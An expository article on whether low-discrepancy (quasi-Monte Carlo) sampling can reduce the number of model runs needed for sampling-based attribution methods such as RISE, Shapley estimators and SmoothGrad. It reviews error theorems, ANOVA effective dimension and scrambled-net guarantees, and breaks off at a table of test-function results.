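# When low-discrepancy sampling makes interpretability estimates cheaper, and when high dimension defeats it

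## Explanation scores as averages over many model runs

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model gives a particular output. One common form of explanation, attribution, assigns each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers also score parts of a model's internal state, such as single neurons, in this way.

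Many attribution methods change the input at random, by hiding parts of it or adding noise, run the model on each changed input, and average the results. The exact score would be an average over every possible change, but there are usually far too many, so these methods average over a sample. An explanation estimator here means a sample average of this kind. A model run is one forward pass through the model, or one forward and one backward pass if the method needs a gradient. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) observed in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that model runs take up most of the computing time, so it can be worth putting considerable effort into choosing the samples.

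Low-discrepancy sampling replaces random perturbations with ones chosen to cover the possibilities more evenly. The technique comes from numerical integration, where it is usually called quasi-Monte Carlo (QMC). There it has sometimes cut the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude and sometimes hardly at all. Writing the estimators as integrals helps show which result to expect for explanations.

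### The estimators as integrals

A computer builds a random perturbation out of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. If one perturbation takes s of them, they form a point u in the s-dimensional unit cube, and the exact score is

μ = ∫ f(u) du, taken over the whole cube.

Here the integrand f covers every step from the random numbers to the score: building the perturbation, running the model, and weighting its output. The number s is the nominal dimension, which depends on the procedure as much as on the problem. Owen (2026) points out in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, a survey for statisticians, that s need not equal the number of variables in the original problem.

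Random-mask scores are a simple case. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the importance of a pixel as the model's average confidence in a class over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. If M is the mask and M(p) its value at pixel p, the score is

S(p) = E( confidence on the masked image × M(p) ) / E( M(p) ).

To make each mask, their program fills a 7×7 grid with zeros and ones, each equally likely, enlarges the grid by interpolation to 224×224 pixels, and shifts the result by a random amount across and down. In the unit cube, grid cell j stays visible when u_j is below 1/2, and two further coordinates set the shift, so the dimension is s = 49 + 2 = 51. (Interpolation produces grey values between 0 and 1, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a pixel's score is exactly the "average confidence when the pixel is visible" only if one ignores them.) Each mask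 requires one model run, and the same runs are used to score every pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They called the method computationally heavy, attributed some noisy maps to sampling error, and left a cleverer choice of fewer masks to future work. Mask counts have not changed much since, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses 4,000, on an 8×8 grid.

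Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution the players are the d features of an input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are visible. Let the features enter one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v at the moment it enters, over all d! orders. Ten features already have 3,628,800 orders. To sample one from the unit cube, draw d uniform numbers, one per feature, and let the features enter from the smallest number to the largest. Then s = d, and the integrand for feature i is

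f(u) = v(S with i added) − v(S), where S holds every feature j with u_j < u_i.

One ordering takes d + 1 model runs, from the empty set to the full set, and gives a sample for each of the d features. If u_i is fixed at q, every other feature is present with probability q, independently of the rest. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the resulting formula, which writes the Shapley value as an integral over q of the average change e_i(q). This integral is one-dimensional, but e_i(q) is itself an average over the other d − 1 features.

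Shapley values can also be estimated from sampled coalitions, the sets of features left visible by an on/off mask. An additive model, with a constant plus one coefficient per visible feature, can be fitted to v by weighted least squares over all coalitions. With the right weights, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, draws coalitions in proportion to those weights and fits the additive model to the sample. The probability of drawing a coalition of size k is then proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), so very small and very large coalitions are the most likely sizes. With ten features, about 39% of draws show only one feature or hide only one. Each draw can use one uniform number to pick the size and d more to pick the members, so s = d + 1, and each coalition requires one model run.

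The regression is less obviously an average than the other estimators are. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) shows that its solution depends on a matrix A and a vector b. A has an exact formula that needs no model runs, and b is the expectation of coalition times output. The paper's unbiased version of KernelSHAP estimates only b. The original estimates both A and b from the same sample, so it is a function of averages, and its bias is hard to analyse. This bias seems to matter little in practice. Over 250 repetitions on one census-income prediction, Covert and Lee found that variance made up nearly all of the error for both versions, and that the original had clearly lower variance.

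Neither Shapley recipe specifies what replaces a hidden feature. If the program draws the replacement from other data, those draws also need random numbers, which increases s.

SmoothGrad is the high-dimensional extreme. A gradient gives the change in the class score for a tiny change in each pixel, and gradient maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averaged the gradient over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Each noise value is the noise level times Φ⁻¹(u_j), where Φ⁻¹ turns a uniform number into a standard Gaussian one, so there is one coordinate per pixel and colour channel, or 150,528 for a 224×224 colour image. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples, but they judged this by eye because they had no ground truth.

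At the other end stands integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It follows the straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say) to the input x, and the score of feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα, for α from 0 to 1,

where F is the model. Only α varies, so s = 1 however many pixels the image has. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calls. They set this against sampling Shapley orderings, where a single ordering of a 100×100 image takes 10,000 runs. Later users have often spent more. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) gives a usual range of 20 to 1,000 steps, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 steps for three families of language models and 1,000 for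 a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly.

| Estimator | Nominal dimension s | Model runs per perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks, 7×7 grid with shift | 51 | 1 |
| Shapley values by orderings, d features | d | d + 1 |
| Shapley values by coalitions, d features | d + 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 1 (with gradient) |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 (with gradient) |

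Integrated gradients needs little further discussion here. It averages over one dimension, where an evenly spaced grid is easy to make and hard to improve on. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), which provides a check on the accuracy of the estimates. When s is larger, a grid requires too many model runs.

### What random sampling costs

The standard remedy is Monte Carlo (MC). Draw n points independently and uniformly from the cube and average the n values of f. Each value has mean μ, so the average also has mean μ, which makes the estimate unbiased. Write σ² for the variance of f(u). Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of the n values has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error, meaning the root mean squared error, is therefore

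σ / √n.

To halve it, √n must double, and n must go up fourfold. One more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times the runs.

The dimension s does not appear in the formula, so two estimators with the same σ have the same error at the same n, whether s is 1 or 150,528. Owen adds that MC is not harmed by high dimension or a rough integrand, but also does not benefit from low dimension or a smooth integrand. Low-discrepancy sampling is meant to exploit low dimension and smoothness.

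With random masks, confidence lies between 0 and 1 and E(M(p)) is 1/2, so the integrand lies between 0 and 2 and σ is at most 1. By the formula, the typical error of a pixel's score is then at most 0.016 with 4,000 masks and 0.011 with 8,000. Halving the first figure takes 16,000 masks. Petsiuk and colleagues gave as one reason for their coarse grid that a larger space of masks needs more samples. They were right in the sense that a single pixel among 50,176 would shift the confidence far less than a grid cell does, while σ might stay much the same, so the error would be much larger than the effect. The size of the space itself does not appear in the formula.

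### Evenly spread points

Independent points form clumps and leave gaps, because no point's position depends on any other's. A grid has no clumps, but it quickly becomes impractical as s grows. Even two levels per coordinate would take 2⁵¹ runs, over two quadrillion, for the mask recipe above. Grids also waste runs, because many points share the same values in any few coordinates. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods* (Hickernell, Kirk and Sorokin, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 64 points in six dimensions, where the points take only four distinct positions in any two coordinates, with sixteen points at each.

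Discrepancy measures how unevenly a set of points fills the unit cube. For any box inside the cube with sides parallel to the axes, we can compare the share of the points that fall in the box with the box's volume. The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two over all such boxes, and low-discrepancy points are placed to keep it small.

The oldest construction, which van der Corput published in 1935, works in one dimension. Each point comes from a whole number, starting at 0, whose binary digits are reversed and placed after the binary point. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so it becomes 0.011, which is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

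| Count | In binary, padded to three digits | Reversed | Point as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 0.100 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 0.010 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 011 | 0.110 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 3/8 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 7/8 |

Even and odd numbers alternate, so the points alternate between the left and right halves of the interval. The first four points fall one in each quarter, and all eight fall one in each eighth. Stopping at any power of two gives an even grid, and continuing refines it without discarding any runs.

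For the simple integrand f(u) = u, whose true average is 0.5, the eight points give an average of 0.4375. The error of 0.0625 is smaller than the typical error of 0.102 for eight independent random points. It arises because each point lies at the left end of its eighth of the interval, which pulls the average down. Repeating the calculation would give the same wrong answer, and the eight values alone don't show how large the error is.

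Randomization fixes this. One method adds the same random number to all eight points, wrapping around at 1. The points stay an eighth apart, so every eighth still holds exactly one. But each point on its own is now equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so each value of f has mean μ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms depend on one another. Its typical error in the example falls to 0.036. Scrambling, which Owen introduced in 1995, randomizes more thoroughly. It flips binary digits at random, and whether a digit flips depends on the digits before it. Here this is equivalent to placing each point independently at random inside its own eighth, and the typical error drops to 0.013. Independent sampling would need 64 runs to match the eight shifted points and 512 to match the eight scrambled ones. We shouldn't expect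 gains this large with a neural network, since a straight line in one dimension is as easy a case as there is.

In several dimensions, each coordinate needs a different sequence, because using the same one would put all the points on the diagonal. Sobol' points, from a 1967 construction by Ilya Sobol', start from the same binary digits but multiply them by a different matrix of zeros and ones for each coordinate. When n is a power of two, each coordinate still has exactly one point in each of n equal intervals. Boxes in two or more coordinates also contain points in proportion to their volume, down to a smallest size that depends on the combination of matrices. Owen shows 32 points in a square that are balanced in this way across 192 different rectangles. But he warns that 1,000 points can do much worse than 1,024 and can even do worse than 512, and that dropping the first few points can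 be very harmful.

Averaging over randomized low-discrepancy points is called randomized quasi-Monte Carlo (RQMC), and it usually uses scrambled Sobol' points. Randomization also keeps SmoothGrad from failing on its first run, because the first unrandomized Sobol' point has every coordinate equal to 0, which Φ⁻¹ maps to minus infinity. Hickernell and colleagues recommend randomizing whenever it is available, partly for this reason.

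The random-mask recipe shows how low-discrepancy sampling might reduce the number of model runs needed. With 4,000 independent masks, a given grid cell is visible in 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The score is divided by the expected count rather than the actual one, so a cell that happens to be visible more often than expected gets a score that is too high, even if the model's output doesn't depend on the image. With 4,096 scrambled Sobol' points, exactly half of the values in each coordinate lie below 1/2, so every cell is visible in exactly 2,048 masks and this source of noise disappears. The balance is exact only before the masks are enlarged and shifted.

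Estimating the error takes more care with RQMC than with MC. The usual method divides the spread of the n values by √n, which assumes that the points are independent. With RQMC, one instead randomizes the whole set several times, independently, and estimates the error from the spread of the resulting averages. Each randomized set is called a replicate, and Owen suggests ten as a reasonable default.

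He tries that default on five functions from science and engineering, each with six to ten inputs, using 1,024 points per replicate. For a model of an electronic circuit, the variance is two million times smaller than under MC with the same total number of evaluations, while for the position of a robot arm it is 3.4 times smaller. These functions have similar nominal dimensions and simple closed formulas, so s cannot explain the difference, and something about how a function combines its inputs must also matter.

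### Splitting a function by how its inputs combine

The ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance") makes this precise. It writes a function of s independent inputs as a sum with one term for every subset of the inputs:

f = μ + (one term for each single input) + (one for each pair) + … + (one for all s together).

The term for input 1 is the average of f with x₁ held fixed, minus μ. The term for inputs 1 and 2 is the average of f with both held fixed, minus μ and their two single-input terms. Terms for larger subsets follow the same pattern, so each term contains only what the terms for smaller subsets leave unexplained. Single-input terms are called main effects, and terms with more inputs are called interactions. A term's interaction order is the number of inputs in its subset. The terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to σ².

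The decomposition matters for sampling because, as Owen explains, the error of an RQMC estimate is a sum of uncorrelated errors, one per ANOVA term. Low-discrepancy points are very evenly spread in any single coordinate and usually well spread in pairs, so they integrate low-order terms accurately if those terms are regular enough (the error theorems specify how regular). In high-order terms the points are about as sparse as random ones, so if the error from these terms is small, it is because they have little variance to begin with.

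Three numbers summarize where the variance lies. The effective dimension in the superposition sense is the smallest r such that terms of order r or less account for 99% of the variance. The effective dimension in the truncation sense is the smallest r such that terms involving only the first r inputs account for 99%. The mean dimension is the average interaction order, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. It ranges from 1, for a function that adds up its inputs' separate effects, to s, the number of inputs. The 99% threshold is a convention, and effective dimension is awkward to estimate. Mean dimension is easier to estimate, as a small example shows.

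Take f = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Hold x₁ fixed and average over x₂: the result is x₁, because the product averages to zero. So the main effects are x₁ and x₂, with variance 1 each, and the interaction is c·x₁x₂, with variance c². The total is 2 + c², and the mean dimension is

(1 + 1 + 2c²) / (2 + c²) = 1 + c² / (2 + c²).

At c = 0.1, the interaction accounts for 0.5% of the variance, so the mean dimension is 1.005 and the effective dimension in the superposition sense is 1. At c = 1, it accounts for a third of the variance, and these dimensions rise to 1.33 and 2. The effective dimension changes from 1 to 2 at c ≈ 0.14, where the interaction reaches 1% of the variance. In the truncation sense, the effective dimension is 2 for every c, because input 1 alone accounts for at most half of the variance. It would fall to 1 if c were 0 and x₁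 had ten times the weight of x₂. A function can therefore have a low effective dimension because its inputs act separately or because only a few of them matter.

Redrawing x₁ while keeping x₂ fixed changes the output by (x₁ − x₁′)(1 + c·x₂), and half the mean square of this change is 1 + c². Redrawing x₂ instead also gives 1 + c², and the two add up to 2 + 2c², the numerator above. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use the same identity for any number of inputs. A function of 784 pixels has more than 10²³⁶ ANOVA terms, but computing its mean dimension requires only 784 of these half mean squares, one per pixel, and the total variance.

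The product of all s inputs, again with mean 0, is the opposite case. If any smaller group of inputs is held fixed, the product averages to zero over the rest, because at least one free factor averages to zero. Every ANOVA term therefore vanishes except the one for all s inputs, and the mean dimension and both effective dimensions equal s. Spreading points evenly in single coordinates and pairs doesn't improve the estimate for such a function. With twenty inputs, the sign of the product depends on all twenty signs, which have 1,048,576 combinations, and 1,024 points cannot cover those evenly. Under MC, this function is no harder to average than any other with the same σ.

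The same product formula can have quite different mean dimensions depending on the distribution of its inputs, including whether they are centred at zero. A model that responds only when all d cells of a mask are visible also outputs a product of d inputs, but these are on/off inputs with mean 1/2 rather than 0. Hoyt and Owen's formula for products gives a mean dimension of (d/2)/(1 − 2⁻ᵈ), which is 24.5 for the 49 cells of a 7×7 grid and 4/3 for two cells.

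The independence assumption holds by construction for the coordinates of the unit cube and the cells of a random-mask grid, but it fails for the pixels of natural images and for the members of a coalition whose size is fixed. To measure the mean dimension of a digit classifier, Hoyt and Owen had to draw each pixel separately from its own histogram, which produces images unlike real digits. They wrote that a way around the assumption would be valuable.

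Sampling error also depends on the dimension of the integrand, which can differ from that of the model. A random-mask score multiplies the model's output by the mask, so even an additive model produces interactions of order two. With Shapley orderings, a feature in an additive model causes the same change whenever it enters, so σ is zero and a single ordering gives the exact answer. Now suppose features i and j interact with strength w, so that adding i changes the output by w more when j is already present. The integrand for i then contains w times a function that is 1 when u_j < u_i and 0 otherwise. This term has variance w²/4, split equally among the two main effects and the interaction, so its mean dimension is 4/3. All the sampling noise in a Shapley ordering therefore comes from interactions in the model, but two thirds of the variance from a pairwise interaction comes from single coordinates,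 where low-discrepancy points work best.

Whether RQMC is worthwhile depends on how many runs it saves. If an RQMC estimate from n runs has variance V, MC needs σ²/V runs to reach the same variance, so the saving is a factor of σ²/(nV). This factor is also the ratio of the two methods' variances at n runs. A ratio of typical errors has to be squared to give the ratio of runs, so if RQMC halves the error at the same n, MC needs four times as many runs to match it.

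Plain MC is also a weak baseline, at least for Shapley values. *ShaplEIG* (2026) lists several established ways to reduce the variance, including paired sampling, which runs each coalition with its complement or each ordering with its reverse. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, report errors up to 11 times lower than those of Permutation SHAP, the most popular MC method, and up to 6.5 times lower than those of KernelSHAP, all without low-discrepancy points. Owen expects little from adding pairing to RQMC, since RQMC points are already almost paired in their low-dimensional projections. The gains from the two methods overlap, so pairing alone might achieve some of the savings that RQMC shows over unpaired MC. For each kind of explanation, the evidence therefore needs to show how many model runs low-discrepancy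 points save at equal accuracy compared with the best sampler already in use.

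## What the error theorems promise and what they assume

The oldest error theorem for QMC multiplies two numbers, one that depends only on the points and one that depends only on the function. The number for the points is the star discrepancy D*. It measures unevenness in the same way as the ordinary discrepancy, but only over boxes that have one corner at the origin. Owen calls this a convenient shortcut, since the discrepancy over all boxes is at most 2^s times as large. The theorem, known as the Koksma-Hlawka inequality, states that

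|estimate − μ| ≤ D* × V(f),

where V(f) is the variation of f in the sense of Hardy and Krause.

With one input, the variation V(f) is the total distance f travels up and down as the input goes from 0 to 1. With several inputs, it also includes their interactions. For a smooth function, we compute the contribution of each non-empty set of inputs by fixing the other inputs at 1, differentiating f once with respect to each input in the set, and averaging the absolute value of the result. With s inputs, V(f) is the sum of these contributions over all 2^s − 1 sets. For f = x₁x₂, each single input contributes 1 and so does the pair, so V(f) = 3.

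The product of ten inputs has a variation of 1,023, although its values stay between 0 and 1 and its standard deviation is only 0.004. MC with 1,024 runs has a typical error of 0.000125 on this function. For the inequality to guarantee an error that small, D* would have to be about one ten-millionth, but even in one dimension 1,024 points cannot get it below about 0.0005. Other functions have infinite variation. Pan and Owen (2021) point out in *The nonzero gain coefficients of Sobol's sequences are always powers of two* that jumps typically make V(f) infinite, and so do kinks, which neural networks often have.

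### A bound that says nothing in ten dimensions

The best known constructions of n points have a star discrepancy of order log(n)^(s−1)/n, with natural logarithms. For a function of bounded variation, the error therefore falls almost as fast as 1/n once n is large enough, while the error of MC falls as 1/√n. The n required can be very large. At n = 1,024, 1/√n is about 0.03. The expression log(n)^(s−1)/n is about 0.007 for s = 2, which looks like a clear gain, but it is about 36,000 for s = 10 and about 10³⁹ for the 51 coordinates of the random-mask recipe. Since D* can never exceed 1, these last two values are uninformative. In ten dimensions the expression drops below 1/√n only at around 10³⁴ points, leaving aside the unknown constants. Bratley, Fox and Niederreiter restricted their 1992 software to 12 dimensions because of these powers of log(n).

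Errors near this size never turn up in applications. Owen and Pan (2021), in *Where are the logs?*, explain that the bound covers the worst function for each set of n points, and that function can change with n. A user has one function and keeps it as n grows. So Owen and Pan looked for single functions that produce large errors for infinitely many n. In one dimension, even f(x) = x does this with van der Corput's points, with an error of order log(n)/n. In s dimensions, a non-constructive proof shows that for any r below (s − 1)/2 there are functions whose error is at least log(n)^r/n for infinitely many n. But nobody seems to have written down a function whose error with Sobol' points provably needs more than one power of log(n). Owen and Pan built two-dimensional candidates around known weaknesses of the points and saw no sign of a second power. A three-dimensional case, which they computed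 for up to 2¹⁰⁰ points, was inconclusive.

The inequality is not useful as an error bar either, because the best known algorithm for computing D* takes on the order of n^(s/2+1) steps, about 10¹⁸ for 1,024 points in ten dimensions, and V(f) is usually far harder to compute than the average μ itself. The inequality is still useful when applied to one ANOVA term at a time. Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, writes the bound as a sum over sets of inputs. Each set contributes the variation of its ANOVA term times the star discrepancy of the points in those coordinates alone. That discrepancy is tiny in one or two coordinates, so the bound is small for any s if the terms for larger sets have little variation.

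### What scrambling adds

Scrambled points have guarantees that do not involve V(f). The theorems concern digital nets, the family that includes Sobol' points. Cut each side of the cube into 1, 2, 4, 8 or more equal parts, choosing separately for each coordinate, and the cube divides into equal boxes. A set of n = 2^m points is a digital net with quality parameter t if every such box of volume 2^t/n holds exactly 2^t points. A smaller t means balance over smaller boxes, and t = 0 is the best possible. After scrambling, the estimate has these properties:

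- It is unbiased.
- If f has finite variance σ², the variance of the estimate falls faster than 1/n as n grows.
- For the same functions, the variance is at most Γσ²/n at every n, where Γ depends on the points and not on f.
- If f is smooth, the variance is of order log(n)^(s−1)/n³. Smooth here means that every mixed derivative taken at most once in each input has a finite mean square.

The one-dimensional case shows where n³ comes from. Scrambling puts one point at random in each interval of length 1/n. A function with slope 1 varies by only 1/n within an interval, so each value has a variance of 1/(12n²) around its interval's mean. Averaging n independent values divides this variance by n, which gives 1/(12n³). With eight points, the typical error is 0.013, as found earlier for f(u) = u. Halving the error takes about 1.6 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for MC.

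In several dimensions, the rate again includes powers of log(n). For s = 10 and n = 1,024, log(n)⁹/n³ is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for the 1/n of MC. The second property gives no rate and no sample size at which the improvement begins. For a finite budget, then, only the third property is certain to apply, and it only limits how much worse than MC the result can be.

Pan and Owen's account of Γ shows how all this works. It splits every ANOVA term further, by scale. A coarse piece of the term for inputs 1 and 2 is constant on each quarter of the square, and finer pieces change from one small box to the next. The variances of the pieces add up to σ². Their errors under scrambling are uncorrelated, so

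variance of the estimate = (1/n) × sum over pieces of (gain × variance of the piece).

Under MC, every piece has a gain of 1. Under scrambling, a piece has a gain of 0 if each of the boxes on which it is constant holds the same number of points, because the points then give its exact average. The finest pieces have a gain of 1, as under MC, and some pieces in between can have a gain above 1. As n increases, the gains of more pieces drop to 0, so the variance eventually falls faster than 1/n. Γ is the largest gain of any piece, and therefore the largest possible ratio of the scrambled variance to the MC variance.

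### How bad the worst case can get

For Sobol' points, the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Pan and Owen prove that Γ is at most 2^(t+s−1), improving on the earlier bound of 2^t·3^s, and that every gain is either 0 or a power of two. Γ also cannot exceed n, the gain at which n runs would be no more accurate than a single run.

Two other constructions have much smaller worst cases. Faure's points use a base b at least as large as s instead of base 2, and their Γ is at most e ≈ 2.72 in any dimension. Halton's points use a different prime base for each coordinate. *Gain coefficients for scrambled Halton points* (Owen and Pan, 2023) proves that their Γ grows only logarithmically with s, and is at most 3/2 + log(s/2) for s between 6 and a million. This bound is 4.7 for the 51 coordinates of a random mask and 12.7 for the 150,528 of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's error with scrambled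 Halton points is therefore at most 3.6 times (the square root of 12.7) its error with MC.

These figures are a poor guide to which points to use. The functions on which Sobol' points do worst are constant on small boxes and alternate rapidly in sign from one box to the next, and Owen and Pan consider such functions extremely unrealistic in many settings. Faure's points have the best guarantee but do worse in practice because their base, b, is large. They need about b^r points to improve on MC for interactions of order r. With 51 inputs the smallest usable base is 53, so pairs take about 2,809 points and triples about 148,877. Judged by worst case, Owen and Pan's ranking from best to worst is Faure, Halton, Sobol', and the order reverses for ordinary functions of many inputs. They suggest considering Halton's points as a compromise because these come second in both rankings. However, scrambled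 Halton points don't attain the n⁻³ rate for smooth functions.

In *Coarse scrambling for Sobol' and Niederreiter sequences*, Suzuki (2025) gets both a logarithmic Γ and a variance near n⁻³ by changing only how the points are scrambled. Ordinary scrambling randomizes one binary digit at a time. Coarse scrambling groups each coordinate's digits into blocks and permutes the possible values of a whole block, so a five-digit block has 32 values to permute. A block's length is the degree of the polynomial that generates its coordinate. Sobol' points are perfectly balanced over boxes cut along these blocks, and coarse scrambling preserves that balance. But later coordinates, which have longer blocks, lose some of their even spread when taken singly or in pairs. In Suzuki's experiments, ordinary scrambling was better for functions sensitive to these low-dimensional projections, while coarse scrambling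 was competitive when the first few inputs carried most of the variance. Coarse scrambling was far better on a 19-dimensional function designed to be unfavourable to ordinary scrambling.

| Scrambled points | Largest ratio to the MC variance | Variance near n⁻³ for smooth functions |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol' | Can grow exponentially with s, at most n | Yes |
| Faure | At most 2.72 | Yes |
| Halton | Grows as log(s) | No |
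| Sobol', coarsely scrambled | Grows as log(s) | Yes |

### How many points an interaction needs

The quality parameter t also affects how many points a net needs before it helps with a given group of inputs. Restricted to the coordinates in the group, the points still form a net, with its own parameter t_u that is often smaller than t. This net guarantees a box its share of the points only if the box's volume is at least 2^(t_u)/n. When n is 2^(t_u), only the whole cube is large enough, and it always contains all the points. Owen therefore gives 2^(t_u+1) as the smallest n at which the net property guarantees anything nontrivial for the group.

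Even then it covers only boxes that halve a single coordinate. The coarsest part of the joint interaction of r inputs is constant within each of the 2^r boxes made by halving every one of their coordinates once. Once n reaches 2^(t+r), Pan and Owen's condition for a zero gain guarantees that the net averages that part without error.

Suzuki gives a formula for the t of Sobol' points, which subtracts one from the degree of each chosen coordinate's polynomial and sums the results. Few polynomials have low degree, so t rises quickly as coordinates are added.

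| Group | t | Guarantee starts, 2^(t+1) | Guarantee covers the whole group jointly, 2^(t+r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 coordinates | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| First 5 | 5 | 64 | 1,024 |
| First 10 | 23 | 17 million | 8.6 billion |
| First 51 | 271 | about 10⁸² | about 10⁹⁷ |

The formula describes the infinite sequence, and a particular set of points can do better, but no construction can balance 2^r boxes with fewer than 2^r points. So Owen does not expect digital nets, scrambled or not, to be much better than Monte Carlo on high-order interactions.

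The t of a group of coordinates depends on which coordinates it contains as well as how many. Any single coordinate of the Sobol' points has t = 0, and so does the pair formed by the first two. For coordinates 38 and 39, whose polynomials have degree 8, the formula only guarantees a t of at most 14, so their joint balance is guaranteed only from 65,536 points. Joe and Kuo took the t of such small groups into account when choosing their widely used constants, which should give most pairs a smaller t than this. Owen advises assigning the first coordinates to the most important inputs, when these are known.

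### Rates that do not depend on dimension

For a broad enough class of functions, every choice of points has a bad worst case. Bakhvalov proved in 1959 that if the class is all functions of s variables with bounded partial derivatives up to order r, then for any n points some function has an error of at least a constant times n^(−r/s). With r = 1 and s = 10, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many runs. Theorists have had to narrow the class to get rates that hold in every dimension, and since a 1998 paper by Sloan and Woźniakowski they have often done so with weights.

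Every set u of inputs gets a weight γ_u, and the size of a function is

‖f‖² = sum over u of (1/γ_u) × (mean square of the mixed derivative in u, after averaging f over the other inputs).

A small weight heavily penalizes variation in that set. Sloan and Woźniakowski used product weights, where each input j has a weight γ_j and a set's weight is the product of its members' weights. With γ_j = 1/j², the pair of inputs 1 and 2 has weight 1/4, and the triple 8, 9 and 10 has weight 1/518,400.

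The theorems then bound the error for the worst function with ‖f‖ at most 1. Guessing that μ is 0 without any runs gives an initial error equal to the largest |μ| among these functions. Integration is strongly tractable if reducing the worst error to ε times this initial error takes at most C/ε^p runs, where neither C nor p depends on s. For product weights, this holds if the γ_j have a finite sum. If their square roots also have a finite sum, p can be close to 1, so the error falls at a rate close to 1/n in any number of dimensions. Weights of 1/j² just miss the second condition, while weights of 1/j^a meet it for any a above 2.

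Owen's 2017 paper works out which functions such weights admit. It scales the class so that the maximum variance of any function in it is 1, which means MC has a typical error of at most 1/√n. With weights 1/j², interactions among three or more inputs then contribute less than 1% of that maximum variance in any function in the class. Terms that involve the tenth input or a later one contribute at most 1%.

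This is because a function must have slope to have variance. A function of one input that averages to zero and has variance 1 must have a mean square slope of at least π², the value for half a wave of a cosine. Each further input in an interaction multiplies this minimum by π². The scaled class limits ‖f‖² to π². Each unit of variance in a triple interaction adds at least π⁶ to ‖f‖² before weighting, and the weights multiply this by at least 36. The interaction's variance can therefore be at most π²/(36π⁶), or about 0.0003. Without the factor of 36 the limit would be about 0.01, so the smoothness requirement restricts the variance more than the weights do. Owen was surprised to find that even a class with equal weights for all sets allows little variance at high orders.

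A function made up entirely of triple interactions can still enter the class if we shrink it enough, but the theorem's error bound is then no smaller than for a function with variance 1. Owen's survey gives a more extreme example, the product f of x_j − 1/2 over the first ten inputs. Its standard deviation is 0.000004, yet under weights 1/j² its size ‖f‖ is 10!, or about 3.6 million. This f belongs to the class and the rate doesn't depend on dimension, but the error bound is proportional to ‖f‖, which makes it useless at any practical n. Owen describes these results as resting on very optimistic assumptions about a function's ANOVA decomposition. These assumptions also exclude functions with jumps, which MC handles without difficulty.

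### New points for high dimension

Recent constructions still need such assumptions. *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (Chen, Jiang and Kirk, 2025) extends a method by Bansal and Jiang that thins out random points. The method starts with n² independent points and splits them in half so that every box made by repeatedly halving the unit cube holds nearly equal numbers from each half. It then splits each half in the same way until there are n sets of n points. Without weights, the error bound contains a power of log(n) that grows with the dimension s, and Chen and colleagues call the bound vacuous in high dimensions. With product weights that decay fast enough, that factor stops growing with s, but another factor proportional to s remains.

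A second version balances only boxes that restrict at most r inputs. Its mean squared error is at most a constant times the sum of two parts:

- log(n)/n times the variance from interactions above order r;
- s^r·log(sn)^(r+1)/n² times a measure of how rough the rest of the function is.

This shows how low effective dimension helps, since only the second part falls faster than MC. The benefit may come late. For s = 51 and r = 2, ignoring the constants and the roughness, the second part drops below the 1/n of MC at about 24 million points. The method is never worse than MC by more than a logarithmic factor. In tests by Chen and colleagues on a function of 100 inputs and on an option-pricing problem, the new points did better than independent points but worse than scrambled Sobol' points.

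Machine learning can also produce the points. Van Huffel, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences*, trained a small network to turn the index i into the i-th point. They first fitted it to a Sobol' sequence, then adjusted it to lower the discrepancy of every initial stretch of the sequence. In four dimensions, its discrepancy was lower than that of Sobol', scrambled Sobol' and Halton points at every length they report. However, they discarded the first 128 Sobol' and Halton points before measuring, which may favour the network because skipping points can spoil the balance of a Sobol' set. Measured discrepancy and a general inequality of the Koksma-Hlawka type support the new points, but there is no new theorem on how their error behaves as n or s grows. The comparison is also in far fewer dimensions than the 51 of a mask.

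### Theorems and test functions

The theorems only loosely match the actual results on Owen's five test functions. The ratios below compare MC with ten replicates of scrambled Sobol' points, using the same total number of function evaluations. The last column gives the exponent p for which the RQMC variance fell as n^-p between the smallest and largest runs; for MC, p would be 1.

| Function | Inputs | Variance ratio, 1,024 points per replicate | Variance ratio, 524,288 points | Power of n |
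|---|---|---|---|---|
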